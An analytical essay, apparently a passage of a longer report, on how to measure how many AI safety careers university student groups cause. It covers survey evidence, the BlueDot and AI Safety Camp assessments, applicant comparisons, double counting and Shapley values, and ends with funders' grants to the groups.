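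The University of Chicago group offers first research projects to very junior students, such as impressive first-years with no research experience. The organiser who estimated that such students take three years or more to enter the field thinks a project can help them qualify for a job at an AI safety organisation about a year sooner. The organiser gave this rough figure in a comment on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv of Georgia Tech's group.

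The value of that year depends on how long the student's work will matter. Suppose she would qualify in four years without the group and three with it. If the critical period for AI safety lasts five years, the group doubles her contribution from one year to two. If it lasts 20 years, the group adds about 6%, and if it ends within three years, the group adds nothing. The Chicago organiser therefore argues that student groups matter most if advanced AI is more than five years away, but admits to being biased because they consider short timelines less likely than most organisers do.

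Yixiong and Parv doubted that many students would gain the year, replying that fewer than about 5% of the new undergraduates who come to them wanting to do research have had no earlier exposure to technical research. They thought a first *published* work on AI safety would shorten the path more. For 2025-26 they planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, who "will get those skills from other places soon anyway". In other words, they thought the group mostly helped those students gain skills a little sooner.

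The answer also depends on what "without the group" means. If one group closed, its members could still take an online course or apply to SPAR. If no student group had ever existed, some of those alternatives might not exist either, because former group members run or teach on them. The share of careers that would not have happened otherwise is therefore probably lower for a single group than for all groups combined. A funder deciding on one grant needs the single-group figure, while the combined figure is the relevant one for judging whether student groups built the field.

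### Interest before the group

Georgia Tech's organisers observed that nearly all the members likely to stay in AI safety had shown an interest early on. They did not say whether "early" meant before these people found the group or during their first weeks in it. The group mostly selected these members if they arrived interested, but the course may have produced their interest if it appeared in the first few sessions.

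Ages at first contact are some evidence. According to Rose, the people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020 had first heard of EA or neighbouring ideas at 20 on average, and 9% had heard of them by 16. Open Philanthropy's more detailed results give a median of 20 and a mean of a little over 21, with 27% having heard by 18. So roughly a quarter knew of the ideas before or around the time they started university, and a university group could not have introduced most of that quarter to them.

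The other three-quarters first heard of these ideas at an age when many people are students. Student groups may have introduced many of them, but people that age could also have found the ideas elsewhere, such as on blogs. Respondents told Open Philanthropy that they had met the ideas through groups, friends, the 80,000 Hours website, Peter Singer's work, the blog Wait But Why and university philosophy classes.

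Open Philanthropy reported that its 2020 respondents thought the best age to first hear of EA would have been 16 on average, about four years before they actually did. Many said that knowing about it before university would have changed what they studied. This makes it plausible that hearing of EA earlier speeds up careers, since choosing the right degree may save a student years. But Open Philanthropy's staff pointed out that respondents may want to seem as if they were always sympathetic to EA, or may misremember their younger selves as closer to their present views.

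However, far more people are interested in AI safety than work in it, and organisers argue that groups help people move from interest to a job. According to the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, people need frequent contact before they will consider switching careers, and reading blogs and listening to speakers is not enough, so the group's organisers put a lot of time into one-to-one meetings. One commenter wrote that the group had played a substantial role in introducing them to existential risk, which eventually led them to research fellowships and to pursuing AI safety full time.

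Both kinds of evidence can apply to the same student. A first-year who has read about AI risk but would take a job at a bank without the group is already interested, and the group could still change their career plans. The counterfactual share depends on how many interested students would enter the field without a group, and neither the observation about early interest nor the ages measure that.

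### Asking people what they would have done

The easiest way to estimate what would have happened without a programme is to ask its participants. When MATS surveyed its alumni about their publications, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. In answer to a separate question, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

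Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, raised two problems with these answers. The 78% combines people who thought the publication possibly would not have happened with people who thought it probably would not have, and only 46% of alumni responded. She also noted that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have found another way into the field.

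Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the programme mainly aims to speed people up, and that converting them is secondary. He quoted one alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS. Another, Jesse Hoogland, thought his research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later. Founders are well placed to judge such questions about their own organisations, but a student can only guess whether she would have found AI safety without a reading group at 19, and gratitude to the people asking may affect her answer.

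### Comparing plans with later careers

If a programme records applicants' plans before they start, an evaluator can check later whose plans changed. The clearest example is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. It covers an online course rather than a student group, though the format of weekly readings and discussion is much the same.

Two years after the course, staff searched online for all 342 people they had accepted and sent out a survey. They concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full time, up from 18 at the start. They then went back to the application forms of the 105 who had entered since:

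- 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course
- 85 had wanted to enter and had tentative plans for doing so, and BlueDot counts them as people it sped up.

On these figures, the counterfactual share is 20 out of 105, or 19%. A programme that only compared the numbers before and after would have claimed credit for all 105.

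The method treats a stated plan as a reliable forecast, but many people who write on an application form that they want to work on AI safety never do. If a quarter of the 85 would have taken other work, the course converted about 21 more people and the counterfactual share doubles to 39%. However, applicants who didn't mention AI safety on the form might still have entered the field. Anyone who applied for a course on AI alignment in early 2022 had some interest in it, and ChatGPT, released later that year, drew in many people who had never taken a course.

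BlueDot has the data to narrow this down, but its analysis omits how many applicants planned to enter the field and did not. If 90% of the applicants with such plans entered, the 85 would probably have done so without the course. If only a third did, entry was far from certain even for motivated people, and the course may have been decisive for more of them.

Counting speed-ups as conversions would greatly increase the total. If, for illustration, each conversion adds ten years of work and each speed-up adds one, the 20 conversions add 200 years and the 85 speed-ups add 85, for a total of 285. Counting all 105 as conversions would give 1,050. With a three-year horizon, the conversions add only 60 years, and the speed-ups account for most of the benefit.

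### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research, a small consultancy, assessed AI Safety Camp by combining a survey with its own search of participants' careers (Holton and Yagudin, 2024, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*). The camp puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor for a few weeks. It isn't a university group, but student groups could copy the method.

Arb's staff looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and took place long enough ago for careers to have developed since. Of these, 21 (20.8%) had no publications related to AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that followed from it. Arb's staff treated this as the optimistic estimate. They then removed anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, assuming such people might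 well have published such work without the camp. That left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

The survey went to participants of every camp, and 24 of 249 replied. Four of them (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them but that they were already heading that way. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Holton and Yagudin also calculated a lower bound of 1.6% (4 of 249), which assumes the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply.

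They considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures and estimated 5-10% for future camps, with 70% confidence. Holton wrote that he had expected nearly all participants to already be on a path into the field, and was surprised to find several who had clearly changed direction.

Arb's lower bound of 1.6% is too low by its own evidence. If the eight people found by searching were real conversions, the rate across all 249 participants was at least 8 out of 249, or 3.2%, even if no other camp converted anyone. The upper bound is less certain. With eight cases in 101, chance alone allows an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%, a wider range than Arb gave.

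The estimate also has sources of error besides chance. The publication test misses people who went into policy, operations or engineering and never published. It also counts people who published an ordinary machine-learning paper as having entered the field, because the criterion included AI as well as AI safety. The filter for research experience excludes a machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp, but keeps a keen undergraduate who would have done safety research anyway. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested. They also assumed that it harmed nobody and that established researchers gained nothing from it, so their 5-10% estimate covers only conversions.

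The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors are former participants. Arb disclosed both facts. One of the people it offered as a typical convert, Gavin Leech, is a co-founder of Arb. The report also gives the number of survey respondents who called the camp pivotal as four in one place and five in another. These are reasons for a second assessor to repeat the search, which would not be difficult with 101 names.

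Dividing the converts by the people who entered the field turns each result into a counterfactual share:

| Evidence | Participants | In the field afterwards | Judged converted | Converted, as share of participants | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, plans compared with careers | 342 | 105 | 20 | 6% | 19% |
| Arb, search for publications | 101 | 21 | 8 | 8% | 38% |
| Arb, survey | 24 | 17 | 4 | 17% | 24% |

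The three counts of people in the field cover slightly different groups. BlueDot's count excludes people who were working on AI safety before the course, Arb's search counts new authors of publications, and Arb's survey includes people with only a side project in AI safety. In all three cases, though, the evaluators credited the programme with well under half of the entrants. If the first two shares held at Georgia Tech, three to six of its roughly 15 placements would not have happened without the group.

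It is hard to say whether the share of people who would not have entered the field without the program is higher or lower for student groups than for BlueDot or the camp. Student groups meet people when they are younger and fewer have made up their minds, which should raise the share. But undergraduates have more time to come across AI safety some other way, which should lower it.

### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

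Rejected applicants make a better comparison group because they show what happened to similar people without the programme. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot and Kairos's Pathfinder. None had published results for any comparison group, although they reject most applicants and, by her account, keep those applicants' scores and contact details. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

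She proposes comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. If selection is noisy, the two groups differ mainly in whether they got a place. As evidence of noise, she cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely moved, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average". An evaluator could look up both groups on LinkedIn 18 months after the decision, without disrupting any cohort.

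Yale's EA group tested how well its admissions interviews predicted which students would become most involved. For several years it interviewed applicants, scored each on six criteria and admitted about 15 a term to its fellowship. Its organisers later ranked the fellows in four cohorts, from spring 2019 to summer 2020, by how involved they became, from those who dropped out to those who went on to run the group. The correlations between this ranking and the interview scores were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none.

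The organisers concluded that their scores had not helped, and stopped recommending selective admission to other groups. The data are too limited to show that scores are useless. With at most 17 people in a cohort, the autumn 2019 result was compatible with a correlation anywhere from −0.37 to 0.69. Commenters also pointed out that the organisers had compared only people they admitted, which hides any difference between strong and weak applicants. By contrast, BlueDot Impact reported in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that its scores did correspond with which participants its facilitators singled out, though it called its measures of strong participants "highly lossy".

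If Yale's scores were mostly noise, its rejected applicants would have made a good comparison group. The organisers knew of about three who later became involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. The low number could mean that the fellowship creates involvement, or that rejection discourages people who would have come to other events. Yale then began to admit everyone it interviewed, which may be the right policy for a student group but leaves no comparison group.

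The EA group at the London School of Economics (LSE) compared the applicants it admitted to one introductory fellowship with the roughly 60% it turned away. Admitted applicants were 35% more likely to get involved in the group's other activities that term, but the difference disappeared once the organisers took interview and application scores into account. This suggests that the organisers had selected students who were already likely to get involved, and that the fellowship did not make them more so.

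This result is a reason to be cautious about raw comparisons, but it is weak evidence that fellowships have no effect. The sample was small, and because the group admitted people by score, few admitted and rejected applicants had similar scores, which makes any remaining effect hard to detect. The organisers measured involvement only while the course was running. They did not measure changes in career plans or independent reading, which they expected to be a major benefit of the fellowship.

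A study of careers would need many more people. Suppose 9% of accepted applicants enter the field and half of them would have done so anyway, so 4.5% of narrowly rejected applicants enter too. Detecting that difference reliably takes nearly 500 people on each side of the cutoff. A group with 20 applicants near the cutoff on each side would have to pool its data with about 24 similar groups. Thomas-Walters reached a similar conclusion about training programmes and recommended pooling their records.

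A staff member at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that its programme exists mainly for the best three participants in each cohort, and that a comparison with near-misses would not measure its effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the effect may be largest near the cutoff. Neither has data. The question matters for student groups because organisers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere concentrate their time on a few outstanding members.

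Applicants who narrowly miss a place may also find help elsewhere. A student rejected from Georgia Tech's fellowship can attend speaker events there, take BlueDot's course or apply again in spring. The comparison would then measure what a place in the fellowship added to the other options, which is less than the effect of having student groups at all.

Kidd objected to randomising places at MATS because its volunteer mentors choose their own fellows and because results would take six to 18 months. Thomas-Walters replied that her design uses only past decisions and so avoids the first problem. ML4Good published its own impact assessment after reading her post, and aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

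Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show whether a group made the field grow, because an alumnus whose career it changed may have taken a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, and suspects that the field is not short of junior researchers. One commenter countered that programmes still save employers the work of finding and assessing candidates. An evaluator could ask hiring managers who their second choice was.

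### Comparing campuses before and after a group starts

Comparing whole universities avoids the problem of rejected applicants attending the same group's events. An evaluator would count how many people from one university entered the field before and after a group started there, and make the same count for those years at a similar university without one. Suppose entrants rise from two to eight at the first university and from two to five at the second. The field grew everywhere, so three of the first university's six extra entrants would probably have come anyway. The group is responsible for the other three, so the counterfactual share is three out of eight, or 38%.

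Comparing universities with and without groups is a weak test because groups do not start at random. The students whose dining-hall meetings became Harvard's AI safety team would have raised Harvard's numbers even without a formal group. MIT was sending many people into longtermist work before its groups got much credit, so an evaluator also needs the earlier count.

Groups that lapse may provide a cleaner test than groups that start. A group often stops running because its organisers graduate and nobody replaces them, so a lapse is weaker evidence of other students' interest than a new group is. If a university's group lapsed for five years and as many people entered the field from those years as from the years around them, the group was probably not converting many. Coefficient Giving and CEA would know when the groups they supported stopped running, and LinkedIn lists most people's graduation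 years. The numbers at any one university would be tiny, so this test too would need data pooled across universities.

### Students the groups put off

None of these estimates includes losses, meaning people who would have entered the field if the programme had not put them off. BlueDot could look for them among the people who had plans to enter the field in 2022 and are not in it now, since some may have changed their minds on the course. If a programme converts 5-10% of its participants but puts off 2% who would otherwise have entered, the losses cancel between a fifth and two-fifths of the gain.

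The best-known criticism is Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). Banerjee, who had resigned as president of Columbia's EA group and left the EA community, argued that university groups have poor norms of reasoning, that retreats can be manipulative and that paying student organisers may do harm. He based most of this on Columbia and on conversations with organisers at other selective American universities, and said he had written more aggressively than he first intended. If he is right about the norms, the students most likely to leave are those who want to argue with the material, and a research field needs such students.

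A CEA staff member replied that retreats had been hugely valuable to her. She said CEA had made its stipends opt-in and was starting a programme to mentor new organisers more closely, but conceded that about one and a half full-time staff were covering roughly 100 groups. One commenter had no firm view on whether to pay organisers, but thought paying too little was safer than paying too much because money adds to the pressure to hold particular opinions. Another commenter had met a prospective organiser who kept pressing EA on his Mormon parents, and worried that families would come to see the groups as cults.

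Students can leave EA without leaving AI safety, and a student who dislikes one group may enter the field through another. Some students passed over Stanford's EA fellowship and later came to dinners there on AI alignment. The EA group at most delayed their entry into the field, but only because someone had set up an alternative.

LSE's study has rare data on who drifts away. Its organisers scored applicants' open-mindedness from their accounts of a time they had changed their minds, and those with high scores got less involved in the group than others. The organisers thought this was most likely due to chance, given the small sample, but suggested that open-minded people may prefer to read widely instead of committing to one society. A commenter suspected that the score had measured something else, such as a willingness to go along with social pressure.

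Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey provides only limited evidence of harm from early contact. Five respondents, about 3% of those who answered, wished they had heard of EA two to four years later than they did, and three of the five had first heard of it by 18. The respondents were people who stayed and did well, so counting the students whom groups drove away would require contacting people on the sign-up lists who stopped coming.

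## Dividing credit between groups and other programmes

Most people who entered AI safety through a student group also had help from elsewhere. Even a perfect count of the people who would not have entered without a group would therefore not show how much credit the group deserves for each career. The most detailed public evidence is the nine career accounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal asked people whose work she rates highly how they came to it and what mattered most. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote his own list. For the other eight, the AI model Claude summarised the story and Bergal added the person's own comments.

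### Two careers, step by step

Adam Kaufman is the Harvard student who joined HAIST's reading group, met Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood Research and stayed on. He also commented on how much each step had mattered:

| Step | Organiser | Kaufman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Reading group and the friends he made there | HAIST | Probably necessary for him to consider the work seriously |
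| Conversation with Shlegeris at a retreat | HAIST and MAIA | Probably decisive for getting his current job |
| Placement at Redwood | MATS and Redwood | Necessary for taking a full-time job there |

The first step influenced whether he worked on AI safety at all, and the other two influenced which organisation he joined. Without the conversation he might have ended up at another AI safety employer, in which case the retreat changed his job but not the size of the field. Kaufman thought he needed a placement at Redwood, though it could have come through MATS or some other way, so Redwood deserves more credit for the last step than MATS does.

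He was less definite about HAIST itself, calling it "probably fairly counterfactual", meaning that things would probably have gone differently without it. He imagined that he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do, but he did not predict that he would have gone into another field.

Gabriel Wu, the student who joined the weekly dining-hall conversations at Harvard, was given a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, when he arrived. Through that group he went to a long workshop in California, and the following winter he took REMIX, a bootcamp in interpretability. There he met the people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and then applied for a summer internship at Redwood. He became director of HAIST after older students graduated. He later worked with the Alignment Research Center, applied to AI labs and joined OpenAI.

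Wu thinks the students at HAIST mattered because they noticed him, believed in him and kept telling him to apply for things. He says this made him a lot more likely to do REMIX. As a made-up example, suppose their encouragement raised his chance of applying from 20% to 80%. Then a quarter of the students in his position who applied would have done so anyway, so the group deserves credit for at most three-quarters of whatever REMIX led to.

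### The group's role in the nine accounts

Six of the nine people belonged to a university group or ran one, and five of those six credit it:

| Person | Connection to a university group | Credits it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Spent time with Cambridge's EA group | Yes, for friends and for making him think about his career |
| Adam Kaufman | Joined HAIST's reading group | Yes |
| Gabriel Wu | Member, then director, of HAIST | Yes |
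| Catherine Brewer | Attended events of Oxford's EA group and helped run its programme | Yes, for the people there |
| Ryan Kidd | Helped run the University of Queensland's EA group | Yes, as his most important influence |
| Rachel Weinberg | Started an EA group at her university | No |
| Max Nadeau | Met the AI safety community at Harvard | Credits the community without naming a group |
| Aric Floyd | Knew the leaders of Stanford's EA group | Credits their personal invitation |
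| Marius Hobbhahn | None mentioned | No |

Bergal calls the accounts partly "cherry-picked" and warns against treating them as representative. Five of the nine name a group, more than twice the rate in the 2023 survey, but a different choice of nine people could have made that number one or eight. She does not report how many people she considered. Like the funder's surveys, the accounts also leave out group members who went into other fields, so they show that a group can change someone's path but not how often this happens.

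The accounts are more useful for showing how groups help. Six of the nine had met EA or worried about advanced AI before university, including four of the five who credit a group. Nanda had come across EA at 14, through a Harry Potter fan novel, and still expected to go into finance. For these people, the groups mostly provided friends who took the subject seriously and told them what to apply for. Someone in the Oxford group told Brewer about a summer research fellowship, much as HAIST's members had told Wu about REMIX. Brewer guesses that the people in Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, which led to the fellowship. A group that works this way needs a fellowship or bootcamp to send people to.

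### Several claims on one career

Suppose a reading group interests a student in AI safety, a retreat introduces her to a researcher, and a mentorship programme trains her for a job. If any one of the three had been missing, she would have become a software engineer. Each organiser can truthfully report one career change, and a funder who adds up their reports will count three career changes instead of one.

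The opposite error is also possible. Another student joins a reading group and takes an online course, and either alone would have brought him into the field. Neither organiser changed his career, because he would have entered the field if just one of the two had been missing. Their reports therefore add up to zero career changes, although he would have gone elsewhere if both had been missing.

Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, gave an example of the first error from charity fundraising. A donor hears about EA from one organisation, signs the giving pledges of two others and donates $1,000 on the advice of a fourth. If each organisation spent $500 on reaching him, each can claim to have raised $2 for every $1 it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

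Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that Hobbhahn founded, shows how easily careers could be counted more than once. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS, and MATS's co-leader has quoted him saying so. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two Apollo founders and four other Apollo jobs among their alumni's positions, according to Holton and Yagudin. Hobbhahn also credits personal grants that let him try AI safety work without worrying about money, people in the San Francisco Bay Area who encouraged him, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. These claims can all be true, but anyone who totals the organisations founded with help from each programme and funder will count Apollo several times.

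A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied to Joey that the problem is smaller in practice, because two organisations are seldom both indispensable. If one had not existed, the people it helped would often have found something similar. The commenter said that 80,000 Hours rarely claims more than 30% of the credit for a career change, and usually models its effect as bringing the change forward by six months to four years. Such discounts reduce double counting, but four programmes that each claim 30% of the credit for the same career change still claim 120% between them. The public counts of placements from Georgia Tech and Kairos are not discounted, so adding them to those of MATS or SPAR would count some people twice.

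### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of people can achieve together, has a method for dividing credit so that the shares always add up to the total. It is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The method imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, a contributor's marginal contribution is how much the result improves when they arrive. Their Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all orders:

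Shapley value of *i* = (1 / *n*!) × sum over all orders of [*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)]

Here *n* is the number of contributors, *n*! is the number of orders in which they can arrive, and *v* is what a given set of them would achieve. For one student's career, *v* is 1 if that set alone would have brought the student into the field and 0 if not.

For the student who needed the group, the retreat and the mentorship programme, the three contributors can arrive in six orders. In each order, the career happens only when the last contributor arrives, so that contributor gets 1 and the other two get 0. Each contributor is last in two of the six orders, so its value is 2/6, or one third.

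If either the group or the course alone would have brought a student into the field, whichever comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets an average credit of one half.

Many students probably fall between these cases. Suppose a student needs a mentorship programme to get a job, but either a group or an online course would have led her to apply. If the three are added one at a time, the mentorship programme is the one that makes the job possible in four of the six possible orders, and the group and the course in one order each.

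| What the student needed | Claims based on "would not have happened without us" | Their sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, retreat and mentorship | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Group or online course | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Mentorship, and either group or course | 1 for mentorship, 0 and 0 for the others | 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The values depend on who counts as a contributor. HAIST ran Kaufman's reading group and helped to run his retreat. If the group and the retreat count as separate contributors, they get two thirds of the credit for the career between them, but if they are merged, they get half. Adding the student as another necessary contributor reduces each third to a quarter.

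In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues for the method but acknowledges that its results depend on how the participants are divided. In one of his invented examples, a government spends $60 million on vaccination, and a small charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the number of people vaccinated. The method puts the charity's cost per vaccination at $0.40 and the government's at $18.46. If the government is treated as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's cost rises to $2.20 and the agencies' falls to about $17. The charity's advantage shrinks from a factor of 46 to a factor of eight, although their actions are the same.

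### Shares of credit or plain counterfactuals

Effective altruists disagree about whether to judge an action by its Shapley value or by its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between the world with the action and the world without it. Sempere argues that counterfactual impact leads people who want to do good to make bad collective choices. For example, 20 people might each choose between an indispensable role in a joint project worth 100 units of good and a solo project worth 10. Judged by counterfactual impact, each gets 100 for joining and 10 for working alone, so all 20 join and produce 100 units in total. Judged by Shapley value, each gets only 5 for joining, an equal share of the 100, so they work alone and produce 200.

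He also notes that when two people do the same thing independently, counterfactual reasoning can give neither of them credit. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at about the same time, and either would have done it without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Similarly, a funder who cut every programme with no counterfactual impact could close both the reading group and the online course, each because the other existed, and so lose the student.

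Defenders of plain counterfactuals rely on an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates it with two people who together save two lives. Neither could have saved anyone alone, and each would have acted whatever the other did. On this view, each should think of herself as having saved two lives, because both victims would have died without her help. Suppose one of them could instead save one life elsewhere on her own. If she counts her share of the joint rescue as one life, the two options look equal to her, but one more person would die if she left.

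A commenter on Joey's post argued that adding up organisations' counterfactual impacts can give a meaningless total even when each figure is correct, because each compares the real world with a different imaginary one. This is how double counting arises. Another commenter had asked organisations how much credit they deserved for a policy change, and got answers such as "40%" that were hard to interpret. Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better.

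The two sides mostly have different situations in mind. Sempere's 20 people are choosing at the same time, and their choices depend on one another. If 19 of them had already committed to the joint project, the last one would add 100 by joining and only 10 by working alone. Parfit's rescuer also knows what the other person will do. The Shapley value can still give the right answer in such cases if the analyst treats settled decisions as fixed, because, as Sempere notes, it equals the counterfactual impact when there is only one contributor.

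For student groups, the right method therefore depends on who is deciding. A donor considering one new group can assume that MATS, SPAR and the online courses will continue either way, so a student who enters the field only because of the group counts as a whole career. The place at MATS also has a cost, even if someone else pays for it.

A funder that pays for many of the steps should look at them together. Another commenter on Joey's post imagined one organisation spending $6 on research and another spending $6 on promoting it. Together they raise $10, and neither would raise anything alone. A donor who funds only the promotion spends $6 to raise $10 if the research will happen anyway, but a donor who funds both spends $12 to raise the same amount. Coefficient Giving is much closer to the second donor's position, because its grantees include university groups, BlueDot, Constellation and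 MATS. It can ask how many people entered the field because of the whole set of programmes and what the set cost, without working out each programme's share. Shapley values are more useful for combining reports from separate organisations without counting anyone twice.

### Early and late programmes

Comparing programmes by their cost per career change assumes that money could move from one to another and still produce careers. That assumption often fails for a reading group and a research placement, because the placement needs applicants and the group's members need somewhere to go. Holton, a co-author of the assessment of AI Safety Camp, sees MATS as the next step for many of the camp's participants. He thinks nobody can cleanly compare the cost per researcher of programmes at different points on the same path, because they are complements, not substitutes.

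Cost per career change is misleading when two organisations each claim full credit for the same people. Suppose a group spends $50,000 and produces ten keen applicants, and a mentorship programme spends $200,000 training them, after which five get jobs. None of the five would have got jobs without both organisations, so the group reports a cost of $10,000 per career change and the mentorship programme reports $40,000. The true cost is their combined spending divided by five, or $50,000. The group looks four times as cost-effective as the programme, but if a funder closed the programme and used the money to open four more groups, there would be 50 keen applicants and no career changes.

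Asking what an extra $50,000 would add at each stage is more useful than dividing credit, and the answer changes as the field does. In a 2024 reply to Holton and Yagudin, Ryan Kidd argued that training and mentorship were the main limit on the number of new AI safety researchers. He thought it was much cheaper to help people understand the problem, which is mostly what student groups do, than to make them employable. Kidd runs a programme that does the more expensive work, which may bias him, but competition for places in 2026 is consistent with his view. MATS's summer programme had about 18 applicants for every place, so a student group member who gets in will often take a place that another applicant would have had, and the group then adds only the difference between the two.

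Sempere gives a similar example in which an organisation has one post and three qualified applicants with no better options. The organisation's Shapley value is 75% of what the post achieves, and each applicant's is about 8%. If AI safety employers have many good candidates for each junior post, whoever creates the post deserves most of the credit, and a group that supplied one of the candidates deserves little. Groups would deserve more credit if good candidates were scarce, or if some of their members founded organisations and created posts themselves.

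Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it does its part of the job and giving the most money to whichever part is the bottleneck. Linda Linsefors, one of AI Safety Camp's organisers, rejected the idea of a pipeline with fixed stages. She wrote that people's stories are less linear, and that a research lead from one year had come back the next as a participant in someone else's project. Her objection makes Kidd's method harder to apply, because a programme without a fixed stage has no single job to measure. It also strengthens Holton's warning, because average costs are even harder to compare when a programme helps some people start and others finish.

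Student groups contribute in the same mix of ways. HAIST introduced some students to AI safety, helped Wu find his next programme, and connected Kaufman to his future employer through a retreat. A single figure for HAIST's cost per career change would average these three kinds of contribution.

### Organisers who benefit from their own groups

Of the six people in Bergal's accounts who were part of a university group, four had run or helped run one. Organisers were also among the people who credited groups in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, but Open Philanthropy did not say how many. Outsiders therefore cannot separate the credit for running a group from the credit for attending one.

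The distinction matters for predicting what a larger programme would achieve. Suppose a group has five organisers and 100 students on its introductory fellowship, and two organisers and two fellowship students enter the field. The overall rate is about 4%, but 40% for organisers and 2% for fellowship students. At these rates, doubling the fellowship with the same five organisers would add two entrants rather than four. A second group with five equally committed organisers would add four, even if its fellowship was no better than the first group's.

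Organisers are also the members most likely to have entered the field anyway. This is clearest for founders, whose original interest cannot have come from a group that did not yet exist. Weinberg got into EA through friends at school and then started a group at her university, so counting her as one of the group's successes would get the order of events wrong. When she listed what had mattered most, she named those friends, her work on a conference called Future Forum, and her decision to start The Curve, a conference on AI, but not the group.

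Running the group may itself have influenced other organisers, as some of Open Philanthropy's respondents said it did for them. Kidd ranks the Queensland group first among seven influences, partly because it introduced him to AI safety and partly because it gave him experience in project management and field-building. He used that experience at MATS, where he got onto the organising team by sending its co-organiser a document on how to improve the programme. If a student has to lead a weekly discussion, answer objections and invite researchers to speak, they have reasons to read more and they meet people whom ordinary members do not.

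If organising is what changes careers, a group is partly a training programme for the few students who run it, and a small group with a weak fellowship could still be worth funding. Paying for more organisers would also do more than enlarging the fellowship, until the extra organisers had no real work to do. But a student who gives a group ten hours a week could have spent those hours on research.

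Organisers create a further risk of double counting because groups influence their careers and they then influence other people's. If the Queensland group takes credit for Kidd's career, it might also take credit for some of the researchers MATS has trained since he joined, and MATS takes credit for them too. The group's share of the credit for those researchers is probably small, because Stanford students had started MATS before Kidd joined, he leads it with Christian Smith, and someone else might have done his job well.

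A survey could partly separate these effects by asking respondents whether they had organised the group they credited, and whether they had decided to work in the field before taking the role. A stronger test would compare students who narrowly won an organising post with those who narrowly lost one, since both wanted the post. Most groups have too few candidates for that, but Kairos supports more than 100 organisers and could pool its accepted and rejected applicants.

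## What a career change costs

To estimate what a career change costs, an evaluator needs a group's spending and its number of entrants over the same years. Nobody appears to have published both for any group. Funders have published their grants to the Harvard and MIT groups, but neither group has published a count of its entrants. Georgia Tech's group has published its placements, but its funder has not published how much the organisers received. Anyone estimating a student group's cost per career change therefore has to guess either the spending or the number of entrants, as well as the counterfactual share.

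### What funders have spent

The largest recorded expense is the $6,798,374 that Open Philanthropy gave to members of its University Organizer Fellowship from 2022 to 2024. A few of them worked with city groups, such as those in Tucson and Leipzig. Divided evenly among the roughly 125 places on Open Philanthropy's list, the money would come to about $18,000 a year per place. The actual split was probably uneven, but Open Philanthropy published only the total.

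Bigger grants went to organisations that support several groups. The Harvard and MIT groups have received money through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that runs AI safety programmes in the Boston area. Open Philanthropy gave CBAI $387,741 for courses and outreach, partly to support the two groups, and $78,000 for a workshop for organisers of AI groups. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the later grants. Its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) and a second entry from that year record separate grants for the Harvard and MIT groups, and its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a larger grant for both.

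The equivalent organisation in London is Arcadia Impact, formerly the London Effective Altruism Hub. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact* (2023) lists its three grants. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project* reports a grant of $886,285 to Kairos to support AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grants, gives the date of that grant in its own *Kairos Project* and also lists a smaller one. Open Philanthropy's *Kuhan Jeyapragasan* describes a grant to one person who travelled between American universities, covering EA groups' expenses and paying their organisers.

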